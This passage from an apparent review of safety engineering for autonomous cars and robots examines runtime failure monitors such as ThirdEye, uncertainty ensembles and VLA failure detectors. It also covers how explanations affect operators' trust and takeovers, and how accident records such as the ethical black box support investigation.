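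Simplex does not require explanations, which makes it a strong alternative to them during operation. But its monitor depends on correct measurements. If perception misses the woman on the crossing, the monitor cannot measure the gap to her. Lidar helps because it can detect a solid object that the software fails to recognise.

### Rules, unfamiliar scenes and reasons

Monitors differ in the signals they read, and therefore in the faults they can catch.

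| Monitor | What it reads | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule monitor | Planned path, speeds and distances | A path too close to a detected person | A person whom perception missed |
| Unfamiliarity or uncertainty monitor | Camera images, or disagreement among several networks | Snow that was absent from the training data | A fault on a familiar street where the networks agree |
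| Explanation monitor | A heatmap, concept score or stated reason | A safe action taken for the wrong reason | A fault that leaves the explanation unchanged |

Yu and colleagues cite Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal limits on safe motion, as an example of a rule monitor. Other monitors compare the planned path with the predicted motion of nearby road users.

Only an explanation monitor has much chance of detecting that the car brakes at the crossing because of the brake lights ahead. The path is safe and the street is familiar, so monitors that check for those things would find nothing wrong. Several networks trained on the same recordings may agree because they all learned the same shortcut. An explanation monitor could compare the objects that perception reports with the planner's concept scores, and raise an alarm if the objects include a pedestrian but the "pedestrian"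 score is low. Motional's safety driver noticed a similar mismatch when the cyclist score stayed low.

Such an alarm calls for a report to the engineers more than an emergency stop, since the car is already braking. It would also need more accurate concept scores than CW-Net's. With CW-Net's miss rate of 23%, the alarm would go off in nearly a quarter of encounters with pedestrians, even if the planner had no fault.

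### ThirdEye and the changing heatmap

In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps can predict that a car is about to leave the road. They used DAVE-2, a network that steers from camera images, in the Udacity driving simulator at 30 mph. For each image, ThirdEye computes gradients on 20 noisy copies and averages them into a heatmap. The heatmap mostly highlighted the edges of the lane in normal driving, but it could also highlight the background before a failure.

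ThirdEye then reduces each heatmap to a score. The researchers tried the heatmap's average brightness, its change since the previous heatmap, and the error an autoencoder made in reproducing it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, with larger errors on inputs unlike its training data. ThirdEye works best when it takes the highest score in each window of about a second. It sets the alarm threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of normal windows.

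The test set contained 349 failures. About a third came from 51 laps in rain, fog, snow or darkness; DAVE-2 had trained only on sunny images. The rest came from 20 sunny laps with deliberately damaged versions of the network, such as one trained on wrong labels. The monitor used for comparison, SelfOracle, applies an autoencoder to the camera image and does not use the driving network.

| Average over all conditions | ThirdEye (change in heatmap) | SelfOracle |
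|---|---|---|
| Failures detected 1 second ahead | 100% | 96% |
| Failures detected 2 seconds ahead | 99% | 87% |
| Failures detected 3 seconds ahead | 98% | 75% |
| Alarms that were correct | 44% | 31% |

ThirdEye outperformed SelfOracle most on the damaged networks, detecting every failure while SelfOracle detected 74%, probably because a damaged network can fail on images that look normal. One such network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight on. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds earlier, whereas SelfOracle's rose only once the car was off the road and the camera showed unfamiliar ground.

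The warning times may be less impressive than they look. Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that the damaged networks are relatively uncertain throughout a drive. An alarm that sounded for a whole lap would count as predicting every failure in it, unless the researchers also counted false alarms on that lap. They describe their counting inconsistently. ThirdEye may partly have been detecting that a network was damaged, which is useful but different from predicting when the car will leave the road.

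ThirdEye also discards most of the explanation. For a heatmap with N values, the change score is

score(t) = (1/N) · Σ [ hᵢ(t) − hᵢ(t − 1) ]

where hᵢ(t) is the brightness of point i at time t. In this formula, increases and decreases cancel. If the highlight moves from a lane marking to a tree and stays equally bright, the score is zero. The researchers describe all their scores as positive, so their software probably takes absolute values somewhere. Even so, the fallback receives only a number, with no record of where the highlight went.

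### Uncertainty monitors did better

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) repeated the comparison on the same kinds of simulated drive, with 265 failures. Tonella and Stocco had also worked on ThirdEye. The study also added two monitors that measure uncertainty. One is a deep ensemble, a group of driving networks trained from different random starting points. The other is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off. Both signal trouble when the networks or runs produce widely different steering angles.

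| Monitor | Failures detected | Alarms that were correct | Computing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 105 times as long as an ensemble |

ThirdEye still detected more failures than SelfOracle, but its precision was now lower. The ranking changed partly because each monitor now used its best threshold, which was stricter for SelfOracle than in the 2022 study. The researchers also matched the windows to each recording's actual frame rate. Because the results are this sensitive to the set-up, both studies call for caution. Grewal and colleagues also had to retrain DAVE-2 for the uncertainty methods, so the monitors did not all use the same driving network, which weakens the comparison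 with ensembles.

The gap between 24% and 78% is nevertheless large, and the five-network ensemble was also the fastest monitor. An ensemble does not explain why the car steers as it does. Both studies tested only lane keeping in one simulator.

### One true alarm in a hundred

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often failures happen. The 2022 tests produced 349 failures in 71 laps, about five per lap, because the researchers set out to cause them. A roadworthy car fails far less often.

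Suppose a failure follows one in every 10,000 time windows, and a monitor detects 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal windows. In a million windows, the monitor detects 90 of the 100 failures. The other 999,900 windows produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are correct, or about one in 112.

With one-second windows, this car gives a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. At ThirdEye's accepted rate of 5%, it would give one every 20 seconds. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 windows.

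Showing that a monitor achieves this takes a lot of normal driving. If no false alarm occurs in N independent windows, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. Demonstrating a rate of 0.009% therefore takes some 33,000 windows, or nine hours of driving, without a false alarm. Both ThirdEye evaluations included only three laps of normal driving, which is too little to demonstrate that rate even if no false alarms occurred.

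How much false alarms matter depends on the fallback. Slowing slightly every 100 seconds would be annoying, but stopping that often on a motorway would be dangerous. The car might therefore slow down after an early, uncertain warning and stop only if the evidence grows. Frequent false alarms also affect how people respond to real alarms.

### Time to compute and time to stop

A correct alarm can still come too late. The car from the Simplex example covers 13.4 metres in a second and needs 15 metres to stop, so a warning one second before it leaves the road doesn't give it enough room to stop. A two-second warning leaves about 0.9 seconds before braking must begin, including the time to compute the score and switch controllers. A small steering correction would need less time.

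ThirdEye would use up much of that margin. If its factor of 105 refers to the five-network ensemble, it took about 0.26 seconds per image, during which the car travels 3.5 metres. At 15 images a second, it would have to skip about three in every four images. Grewal and colleagues ran all the monitors without a graphics card, so better hardware would help, but the method would still need 20 gradient calculations per image. Engineers debugging a recording can easily wait a fraction of a second for each heatmap.

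### Failure detectors for vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models need monitors because they often fail at unfamiliar tasks. A monitor can use the values that a model's layers compute while producing an action, and obtaining these values takes little extra computation. *SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector, a small network that takes the last layer's values and outputs a failure score. It trains the detector on successful and failed attempts at several tasks, then tests it on other tasks.

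The test measured how often a method gives a randomly chosen failed attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50%. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the detector averaged 78%, while the best method based on the model's confidence in its own output reached 62%. The detector took less than a millisecond, whereas some other methods require the model to generate many alternative actions.

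The researchers also tested it on a real Franka robot arm, with 60 attempts at each of 13 tasks, and one version outperformed all the competing methods. In two of the failures they describe, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. That was too late to prevent the failure, though an alarm at that point can still prevent further damage.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the detector's threshold using scores from past successful attempts. The threshold limits the share of new successful attempts that trigger an alarm at any point. This is more useful than a limit for each time window, which would let false alarms accumulate over a long task. The limit is guaranteed only if new attempts resemble the past ones, which is doubtful when the robot performs a new task.

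The method in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure. It measures how far the last layer's current values are from those seen in training, and combines this with a check on whether successive plans agree where they overlap in time.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured whether alarms come early enough to be useful. They ran the OpenVLA model 500 times on ten simulated household tasks, such as putting two coffee pots on a stove. For failed attempts, they restored saved moments from the simulation and let the model try again from there, usually four times. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which almost none of these retries succeeded.

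| Failure probability that triggers the alarm | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

None of these settings would make a satisfactory safety monitor. The strictest still interrupts one successful attempt in seven and gives no timely warning of two-thirds of the failures. The estimates are rough because four tries give little evidence about the chance of recovery, and another controller or a person might have rescued attempts that OpenVLA could not.

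### Checking a stated reason against the path

When a driving model writes out its reasons, a monitor can also check whether the planned path carries out the stated manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues built such a monitor for Alpamayo 1.5, using a language model to do the check. The language model made mistakes when given raw coordinates, because following a bend can look like changing lanes, so they added the path's position relative to the lane. Across four language models, this raised a combined measure of precision and detection (where 1 is perfect) from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82.

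Among the outputs with sound reasons, 7 of the 26 paths that did not match the reason were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. A monitor that flagged every mismatch and nothing else would raise 26 alarms, 7 of them for unsafe paths, and would miss the other 2 unsafe paths. That is a much better ratio than one in 112, but it is weak evidence about ordinary driving because the researchers chose the scenes for variety. They had also removed the unsound reasons by hand, which a monitor in a moving car cannot do. The drives were simulations reconstructed from real recordings.

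A monitor that compares the model's text with its planned path can show what went wrong, for example that the stated plan was to turn left but the path runs into the kerb. It needs no examples of crashes, because it takes the rule for each check from the model's own text. It can't detect a mistake that the text and the path share, because the two still match.

### TRACE and the audit score

Robots can also log explanations for people to read after the event. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes TRACE, a system for machines such as warehouse robots that records each decision in four layers. The first links every detected object to sensor readings, and the second records inferences, such as that an aisle is blocked. The third stores the chosen action, the alternatives and what would have changed the choice. The fourth compares the intended movement with the actual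 one and flags differences, which is the closest TRACE comes to a monitor. Temel did not measure whether these flags predict failures.

In one example, the robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away and logs that it would only have slowed down at 2 metres or more. Temel scores the log in three ways:

| Metric | What it measures | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence traceability | Share of the factors in a decision that the log links to a sensor reading | 98.6% |
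| Temporal continuity | Share of the operating time that the records cover | 99.0% |
| Decision reconstructability | Share of decisions with the action, alternatives and reason all in the log | 98.1% |

These scores come from 500 simulated decisions, with no physical robot. Temel reports that 23 of the 500 decisions could not be fully reconstructed, which would make the last score 95.4%. The simulation cut off the reason in 2% of cases and lost the record of what would have changed the choice in 2.5%, leaving about 95.5% intact. The score therefore mostly reflects the fault rates that Temel chose. The much lower scores for LIME and Shapley values are estimates, because Temel did not run those methods.

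Decision reconstructability also checks only that a reason is present, so a robot that logged "pedestrian" for every stop could score 100%. TRACE works best when the robot's modules already output detected objects and candidate actions for TRACE to record. A single network that turns images directly into steering may have no list of alternatives to log, and any reason it gives would need a separate test of faithfulness.

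### Does a monitor need a readable signal?

Rogers and colleagues compared readable and unreadable signals from the same robot model. To produce the readable signal, they used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's values as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The hope is that each feature stands for something recognisable. On the measure where guessing scores 50%, predictions from these features scored 81%, and predictions from the raw values scored 80%. Before the point of no return, the scores were 71% and 65%, but the margins of error overlap widely. Making the signal more readable did not reduce accuracy, and any gain was too small to establish.

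Ensembles also outperformed heatmaps, and the detector on the Franka arm used raw values. The evidence so far suggests that an alarm needs an informative signal, which need not be an explanation. Even an unfaithful heatmap, one that misrepresents why the car steers as it does, could predict failures well if it changes reliably before them.

The features were also only partly readable. One was strongly active in 30 attempts, 29 of which failed, and the researchers noticed that the robot was often almost motionless beside its target at those moments. They had a vision-language model describe such features, then tested whether another model could use the descriptions to predict when a feature would be active. The average score was 76%, compared with 58% for descriptions of other features, but one description scored 42%, worse than guessing. Rogers and colleagues treat the features as signs of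 failure rather than causes.

A readable signal could be more useful after the alarm, when the robot has to choose a response. A failure score alone justifies little more than slowing down, stopping or asking for help. If the alarm identifies a gripper stuck beside a pot handle, the robot could back away and try a new grasp. None of these studies tested whether such descriptions improve recovery. A wrong description could also trigger the wrong manoeuvre when an alarm without a description would have stopped the robot.

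## How explanations change what operators do

The fallback after an alarm is sometimes an operator, someone who supervises a robot, takes over from it or gets it working again, such as a safety driver or a remote assistant. Explanations make the robot safer here only if they lead the operator to act better. Most experiments measure something else, usually how people feel about the robot.

### When more trust means more risk

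Researchers measure whether people like an explanation, say they trust the robot, correctly predict what it will do, and act safely. These four outcomes are easy to confuse. A passenger can like a reassuring message that is false, and a driver can predict that the car will ignore a cyclist and still brake too late. The Concept-Wrapper Network helped people make this kind of prediction.

Stated trust is the hardest outcome to interpret, because trusting a robot is only safe when the robot is right. Suppose a safety driver watches a car plan 1,000 manoeuvres, 10 of which are dangerous mistakes. In this invented example, explanations make the driver more willing to accept whatever the car does:

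| Driver's response | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right plan (correct reliance) | 891 | 980 |
| Interrupts a right plan (under-reliance) | 99 | 10 |
| Interrupts a wrong plan (correct intervention) | 6 | 2 |
| Accepts a wrong plan (over-reliance) | 4 | 8 |

With explanations, the driver responds correctly 982 times instead of 897, and would probably report more trust in the car, but also lets twice as many dangerous mistakes go ahead. The driver makes 89 fewer needless interventions and lets through 4 more mistakes, so explanations increase the total harm if a mistake is more than about 22 times as harmful as a needless intervention. The difference in harm can be larger than that, because failing to brake for a pedestrian may kill her, while braking needlessly on an empty road harms nobody.

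The driver's trust also became less well calibrated. The share of right plans the driver accepted rose from 90% to 99%, but the share of wrong plans accepted rose from 40% to 80%, so the driver became worse at telling them apart. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) argue in *TimelyTale* that explanations should calibrate trust and not simply raise it. An experiment can test calibration only if the robot is sometimes wrong and the researchers count those cases separately.

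### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an influential experiment on explanations for drivers. In a simulator, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a car that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before the car braked, one group heard how it would act ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"). A fourth group heard nothing.

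Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead". Hearing only "Obstacle ahead" made no difference compared with silence. Drivers rated the car as more helpful and reliable when they heard a reason, but those who heard both parts reported the most negative feelings, even though they drove most safely.

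The evidence that the messages made driving safer is weak. Koo and colleagues recorded six measures of driving, and the groups did not differ significantly in collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs or driving time. For the sixth measure, running over the road edge, the test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011. If the messages had no effect, at least one of six independent measures would produce a result that strong about 6% of the time. The printed scores for drivers' feelings are also inconsistent with the stated scoring, because the group described as least positive has the higher number on a scale where higher means more positive.

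The car braked by itself, so the drivers did not need the message "Car is braking" to avoid the obstacle. Koo and colleagues suggest that the message made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. This is plausible, but Koo and colleagues did not measure it.

The medium may affect how people feel about a longer message. *Providing Explainability in Safety-Critical Automated Driving Situations through Augmented Reality Windshield HMIs* (2023) showed 24 people the information on a virtual windscreen. They reported the most confidence and awareness when it included both the how and the why.

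### What passengers report

Passengers usually can't intervene, so studies of them mostly measure feelings. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) used mixed-reality displays to test explanations in real vehicles on the road. Some passengers' displays marked what the car had detected, others what it was attending to, and others both. The displays ran either constantly or only when the traffic was risky.

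Displaying what the car had detected improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and their own awareness without adding mental effort, although the display did not explain why the car acted. Limiting the display to risky moments was most useful for passengers who felt overwhelmed. These findings are useful to designers, but passengers' safety ratings do not measure how safely the car drives.

The timing and content of an explanation also affect trust. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) compared explanations given before and after an automated car acted, with 32 people in a driving simulator. Explanations given beforehand were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car, but anxiety and mental workload did not differ. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) varied the content of explanations for 340 online participants. An explanation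 could point out an object, say what the object meant for the car, or predict what would happen next. Trust was highest when the explanation said what the object meant, but people found that version more mentally demanding.

In a simulator study of passengers' anxiety, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) varied how specific the explanations were and how often the car's perception was wrong. Passengers felt safer with specific explanations when the car made few errors. When the car made more errors, specific explanations revealed them and passengers became more anxious. Passengers also felt less safe with vague explanations, even though these hid the errors.

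It would be a mistake for a car with poor perception to reveal less to a safety driver, even if doing so might keep passengers calm. A driver whose car confuses cyclists with pedestrians has good reason to worry, and the worry may prompt them to watch the road. Anxiety can also impair driving, so researchers would need to measure whether these drivers intervene at the right moments.

### Seven seconds to take over

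A driver who has been reading or watching a film has a limited time to take over from the automation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. It distinguishes the time budget, which runs from the request until the automation can no longer handle the situation, from the takeover time, which ends when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. Experimenters commonly give drivers a time budget of seven seconds. At 100 km/h, the speed in the Delft simulator experiment *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a car covers about 194 metres in that time.

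According to a meta-analysis that Liang and colleagues cite, the average takeover time is 2.72 seconds. The driver then has to steer or brake around the hazard. In one experiment in their review, drivers needed at least four seconds for this to keep collisions below the researchers' limit. That leaves at most three of the seven seconds for the driver to notice the request, look up and decide, and the average driver takes nearly that long.

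A synthetic voice that speaks 150 words a minute needs the following times for these messages:

| Message | Words | Time to say it |
|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle ahead" | 2 | 0.8 s |
| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | 7 | 2.8 s |
| "Take over, because roadworks have closed the right lane and a lorry hides the gap" | 15 | 6.0 s |

Drivers can listen while they look up, so these times do not simply add to the takeover time. Two words can direct a driver's eyes to the road with almost no delay. But a driver who waited for the end of the longest message would have one second left to act. That isn't enough time to judge whether the message was true, because the driver would have to find the roadworks and the lorry and compare them with what the voice said. A message can therefore direct attention during a takeover, but it can't help the driver review the car's reasoning.

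Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Within a study, a minority of drivers usually took much longer than the rest, so the average understates how long the slowest drivers take. Drivers took over faster in real cars than in simulators. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers with an average time of 1.14 seconds, but their test drivers were already watching the road, so this average is a poor guide to how someone reading a book would react.

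A driver can react quickly to a takeover request without understanding the situation. In a simulator, fifty people played a tablet game until the car asked them to take over near hidden hazards. Those given four seconds' notice looked at 29% of the hazards, and those given six seconds looked at 47%.

Extra information has had mixed effects on takeovers. *Adding visual contextual information* reports that such information changed where drivers looked, but not their takeover decisions or response times. In another simulator, 25 drivers saw overlays on the road scene, including an arrow that recommended a manoeuvre and a coloured carpet that marked the safe lane. The overlays did not speed up drivers' first reactions, but with the arrow or the carpet, drivers more often chose correctly between braking and changing lanes. The arrow is advice, though, and a driver with no time to check it will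 probably follow it even when it is wrong.

In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better awareness of the situation responded faster, but spare mental capacity mattered more for how well they then drove. A message that improves awareness but uses up that capacity could therefore speed up the driver's response and worsen the driving that follows.

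Simpler changes may help as much as an explanation. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers watching a video took over in 2.42 seconds after a visual request, and in 1.88 seconds when a vibration accompanied it. The difference is small compared with the variation between drivers, but drivers don't have to interpret a vibration.

More warning time also helps, up to a point. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that each extra second of warning lengthens takeover time by only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, which leaves most of that second for driving. But a very early request can look like a false alarm, and the driver may ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose setting the warning time for each situation by predicting the driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. In the experiments they tabulate, the recommended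 warning times left an average buffer of about six seconds.

A car can give its driver enough time to take over only if it detects the problem early enough. The ThirdEye evaluation tested warnings given one to three seconds ahead, which is too little time to hand over to someone reading a book. When a fault appears that late, another program has to take over instead of the driver, however good the explanation is.

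### Supervising several unmanned vehicles

Military researchers have studied operators who have more time and must make more decisions. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people direct a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan. The plan it ranked first was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent lacked information that the operator had, such as the commander's intentions.

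Each participant worked with an agent at three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, the agent showed its plan. The next level added its reasoning, and the highest added the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. As transparency increased, operators made better decisions about which plan to use, and they trusted the agent more. Their response time and workload did not increase, whereas earlier experiments had found that transparency increased both.

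This is stronger evidence than most of the driving studies provide, because the agent made mistakes and the researchers scored the decisions. The operators also had an independent way to detect the mistakes, since they could see, for example, when the agent's reasoning put speed first but the commander had asked for stealth. A driver may have no such way to tell that the car has failed to detect a pedestrian in the dark.

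How often an agent makes mistakes also affects whether people check its reasoning. They have good cause to keep checking when it is wrong in three missions out of eight. If it were wrong once in 10,000 missions, few operators would still be reading the explanations when that mission came. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people would supervise a mature robot fleet.

*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports similar benefits from two interfaces, one for managing a team of vehicles and one for infantry working with a ground robot. People performed better and had better calibrated trust when the interfaces were more transparent. But more detail does not always help. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied complacency, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them. Participants guided a convoy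 while an agent suggested six route changes, two of them wrong. When people had little other information about the route, seeing the agent's reasons helped them reject the wrong suggestions. Adding details that were hard to interpret made them more complacent again.

The two experiments added different information at the highest level of transparency, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. An estimate of how a plan will turn out is directly relevant to whether an operator should choose it. A detail whose relevance is unclear gives the operator more to read without helping them decide, which makes it tempting to defer to the agent.

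### Helping a robot that is stuck

When a robot fails at a household task, it can usually wait for help, but the person helping may know nothing about robots. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) asked which kind of explanation lets a non-expert find the fault and choose a remedy. Their robot picked up objects in a home and put them elsewhere.

If the robot can't pick up a cup, an action-based explanation would be that it could not grasp the cup, which the person can already see. A context-based explanation adds the cause in the surroundings, such as a box in the way. This suggests a remedy, which is to move the box. A third type also includes what the robot had already done, such as finding the cup and moving towards it.

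*Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier version of the work, found that people chose remedies significantly better when explanations included context than when they had no explanation or one that covered only the action. In the 2021 study, explanations that combined context with the history of past actions worked best. Das and colleagues also trained a network to write such explanations, and non-experts did as well with these as with handwritten ones, including in an office the network had not been trained on.

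Choosing the right remedy is close to acting safely, and a merely plausible explanation would not lead people to it. But the researchers knew the cause of each failure, and there were few possible failures. REFLECT and HEXAR address the harder problem of finding the cause from a robot's own records. If an explanation wrongly identifies a box as the cause when the real fault is a loose gripper, including context could make it mislead the helper more than a vague explanation would. A test of this would give people some confident but wrong explanations and record how long they take to abandon them.

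A helper who reaches into a robot's workspace to remove a box also needs to know, for their own safety, whether the arm might start moving again. An explanation of the failure may not include this information.

### When an explanation makes bad advice persuasive

The best-known evidence that explanations can cause over-reliance comes from outside robotics. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answers, right or wrong. People working with the assistant were no more accurate when they saw explanations than when they saw only its confidence.

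Later work suggests when this can be avoided. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. People accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations when the maze was hard, because following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes.

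For robots, this means an explanation helps if it makes a decision easier to check than to work out from scratch. Mercado's operators could compare the agent's reasons with their orders, and Das's helpers could look for the box. A driver with three seconds has no similar way to check a claim about what another driver is about to do.

Explanations that are obviously wrong have the opposite effect on trust. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) showed people videos of automated drives with spoken and written explanations. Some explanations gave the wrong reason for a correct action, such as "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" when it was a pedestrian. Others also misstated the action. People became less comfortable relying on the car and rated its driving as worse, even though the car drove identically in every version.

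That reaction is reasonable if the explanation is faithful, because a car that confuses cyclists with pedestrians may misjudge how they will move. If the explanation came from a separate caption generator, the error might have nothing to do with the driving, and people could end up distrusting a car that drives well. Either way, viewers could see the pedestrian and catch the error. An explanation that is wrong about something they can't see, such as a car hidden behind a lorry, would probably gain their trust instead.

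### Uncertainty, surprise and training

One proposed remedy is to show how uncertain the robot is. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car assistant should speak, cites evidence that this can help people judge what the system can do. But the displayed confidence has to be accurate, since a network that shows 99% confidence on an unfamiliar street will mislead the driver more than one that shows no number. Drivers also need to see the uncertainty before the takeover, because a driver with three seconds to act can't tell from "60% sure" whether to brake.

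Another remedy is to explain only surprising or risky events. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of how necessary an explanation was for 1,103 driving clips. According to the summary in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), people mostly wanted explanations in emergencies and near-crashes. Drivers have the least time to use an explanation at those moments, but one given after a near-crash could still correct their mental model, meaning their beliefs about how the car works, before the next trip.

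*Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise rule based on where the driver is looking. If the car slows for a pedestrian whom the driver has already noticed, an explanation is redundant and adds mental load. If the driver has not noticed the pedestrian, the same explanation becomes critical for safety. The car would track the driver's gaze and speak only in the second case. The field work behind the proposal studied how 37 experienced drivers explain their own driving. It did not test whether the rule prevents accidents.

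The rule would reduce unnecessary explanations, but eye trackers record where drivers look, and a driver can look at a pedestrian without noticing her. More seriously, the car can only point out what it has detected. If it misses a pedestrian on the crossing, it gives no explanation, and a driver who has come to expect warnings of danger may take the silence as a sign that the road is clear.

A constant display of what the car has detected, like the one passengers saw in Kim and colleagues' road study, avoids part of this problem. A driver who sees the woman through the windscreen but not on the display knows something is wrong, even without an explanation of the planner's reasoning. This works only for drivers who are watching the road, and nobody in that study had to notice an object missing from the display.

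Training takes place before the drive, so it doesn't compete for the driver's attention. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a study of takeovers in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust once the car had clearly demonstrated its limits. A training session could include a cyclist the car doesn't respond to and an explanation that is plainly false. Trainers could then measure how often people accept wrong plans, which a trust questionnaire would not measure. Repeating the test months later would also matter, because a long run of uneventful drives may undo the training's effect.

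### Remote assistants

A remote assistant helps a vehicle from a control room, usually after it has stopped because it cannot decide what to do. For example, the assistant may confirm that the vehicle can cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry. Seven-second takeover budgets do not apply, since a stopped car can wait, although waiting in a live traffic lane or in front of an ambulance is dangerous. A remote driver, who steers a moving vehicle over a network, has even less time than a driver on board because the video and commands take time to travel.

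Remote assistants have more time than drivers but less information. They don't feel the car brake or hear a siren unless the system transmits it, and they can't lean forward to see past the lorry. They may also connect without having seen what led to the stop. An explanation such as "stopped because the lorry appears to be moving off" saves them from having to work out why the car stopped, much as the history of past actions helped the people in Das's experiment.

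The assistant's view and the explanation both come from the vehicle, so one fault can affect both. If a dirty camera hides a cyclist from the planner, it may also hide the cyclist from the assistant, and the explanation will then match the picture. The assistant needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same fault, such as raw video from another angle or unclassified lidar returns. Marking the hazards the car has detected may not be enough. When 37 people watched short road videos with and without boxes drawn around hazards, the boxes changed how difficult they found the task but not how critical they judged the hazards.

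Reading time also adds up across a fleet. Suppose one assistant serves 20 vehicles, each of which asks for help twice an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. The assistant is busy for 20 minutes in every hour, so if requests arrive at random, a third of them have to wait. If an explanation adds 10 seconds to each request, the share that has to wait rises to 44%. If it instead shortens each request by 10 seconds, because the assistant spends less time working out what happened, the share falls to 22%. Fleet operators could easily measure the effect on request times with their ordinary logs.

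They could also measure over-reliance. Even where the law requires a person to oversee the robot, an assistant who approves nearly every plan may be checking very little. A company could insert simulated requests with known mistakes and compare how often assistants approve them with and without explanations. The experiments on unmanned vehicles are the closest existing model, but a useful test would need mistakes to be much rarer than three in eight, so that assistants don't learn to expect them.

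## How a robot's decision is reconstructed after an accident

When a robot injures someone despite its monitors and its operator, investigators have to work out what went wrong from the remaining evidence. This includes the record, which is the stored data on what the robot sensed, decided and commanded. A reconstruction combines the record with video, physical traces and witness statements to establish what happened, while an explanation identifies what caused the robot's decision.

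Suppose the car at the crossing hits the woman:

| | What it contains | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Lidar reported an object 30 metres ahead, and the planner requested no braking | The sensors detected something and the car did not respond |
| Reconstruction | She was in plain view for 3 seconds, and the car was travelling at 12 metres per second | The car had room to stop |
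| Explanation | The planner predicted that she would wait, and would have braked if it had predicted that she would cross | The prediction needs repair, not the sensors or the brakes |

A record contains only what happened, so it can't explain an accident by itself. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) cites the philosopher David Lewis, who held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. The paper describes three levels of causal reasoning, the highest of which includes questions such as "What if I had acted differently?" An investigator can answer such questions by reading the software's rules, or by changing one thing in a simulation of the accident and running it again.

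### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and so establish who was accountable.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal for a robot data recorder into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. One entry identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. Others can hold motor commands and actual positions, sensor readings, camera frames, sound, users' commands and a code for each decision. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the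 memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest, so someone has to secure the data soon after an accident.

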